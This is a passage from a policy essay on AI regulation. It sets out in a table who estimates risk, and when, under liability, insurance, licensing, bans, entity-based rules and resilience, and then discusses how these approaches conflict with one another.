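|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for harm the company can pay for | The company | Before it acts |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer | When it sets the premium |
| Punitive damages for possible catastrophes | A court | After a smaller accident |
| Licensing | The licensing body | Before release |
| Ban | Legislators or treaty negotiators | When they draw the line |
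| Entity-based regulation | Depends on the duties it imposes | Throughout development |
| Resilience | Whoever decides which defences to pay for | Before the harm |

Strict liability for harms that the liable party can afford to pay for is the closest to a true alternative to risk regulation, because the state doesn't have to estimate risk. It needs to know only what happened and how much damage it caused. A permanent ban is also an alternative, because no later estimate of benefits can justify an exception once legislators have passed it. Building resilience doesn't require forecasting which model will cause harm, but a government with a limited budget must still decide whether to protect hospitals or power stations first.

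Licensing is a stricter form of risk regulation, in which the developer carries the burden of proof. Entity-based regulation instead concerns whom to regulate, and a government could combine it with anything from public reporting to licences.

Some of these approaches conflict with each other. A licence can weaken liability, because a company may argue that officials have already approved its product. In 2008 the US Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from the maker of a medical device that had passed the strictest federal review, and blocked an injured patient's claims under state law. Resilience and licensing conflict over open-weight models, because anyone can use them, which helps defenders but also prevents a licensing body from recalling them.
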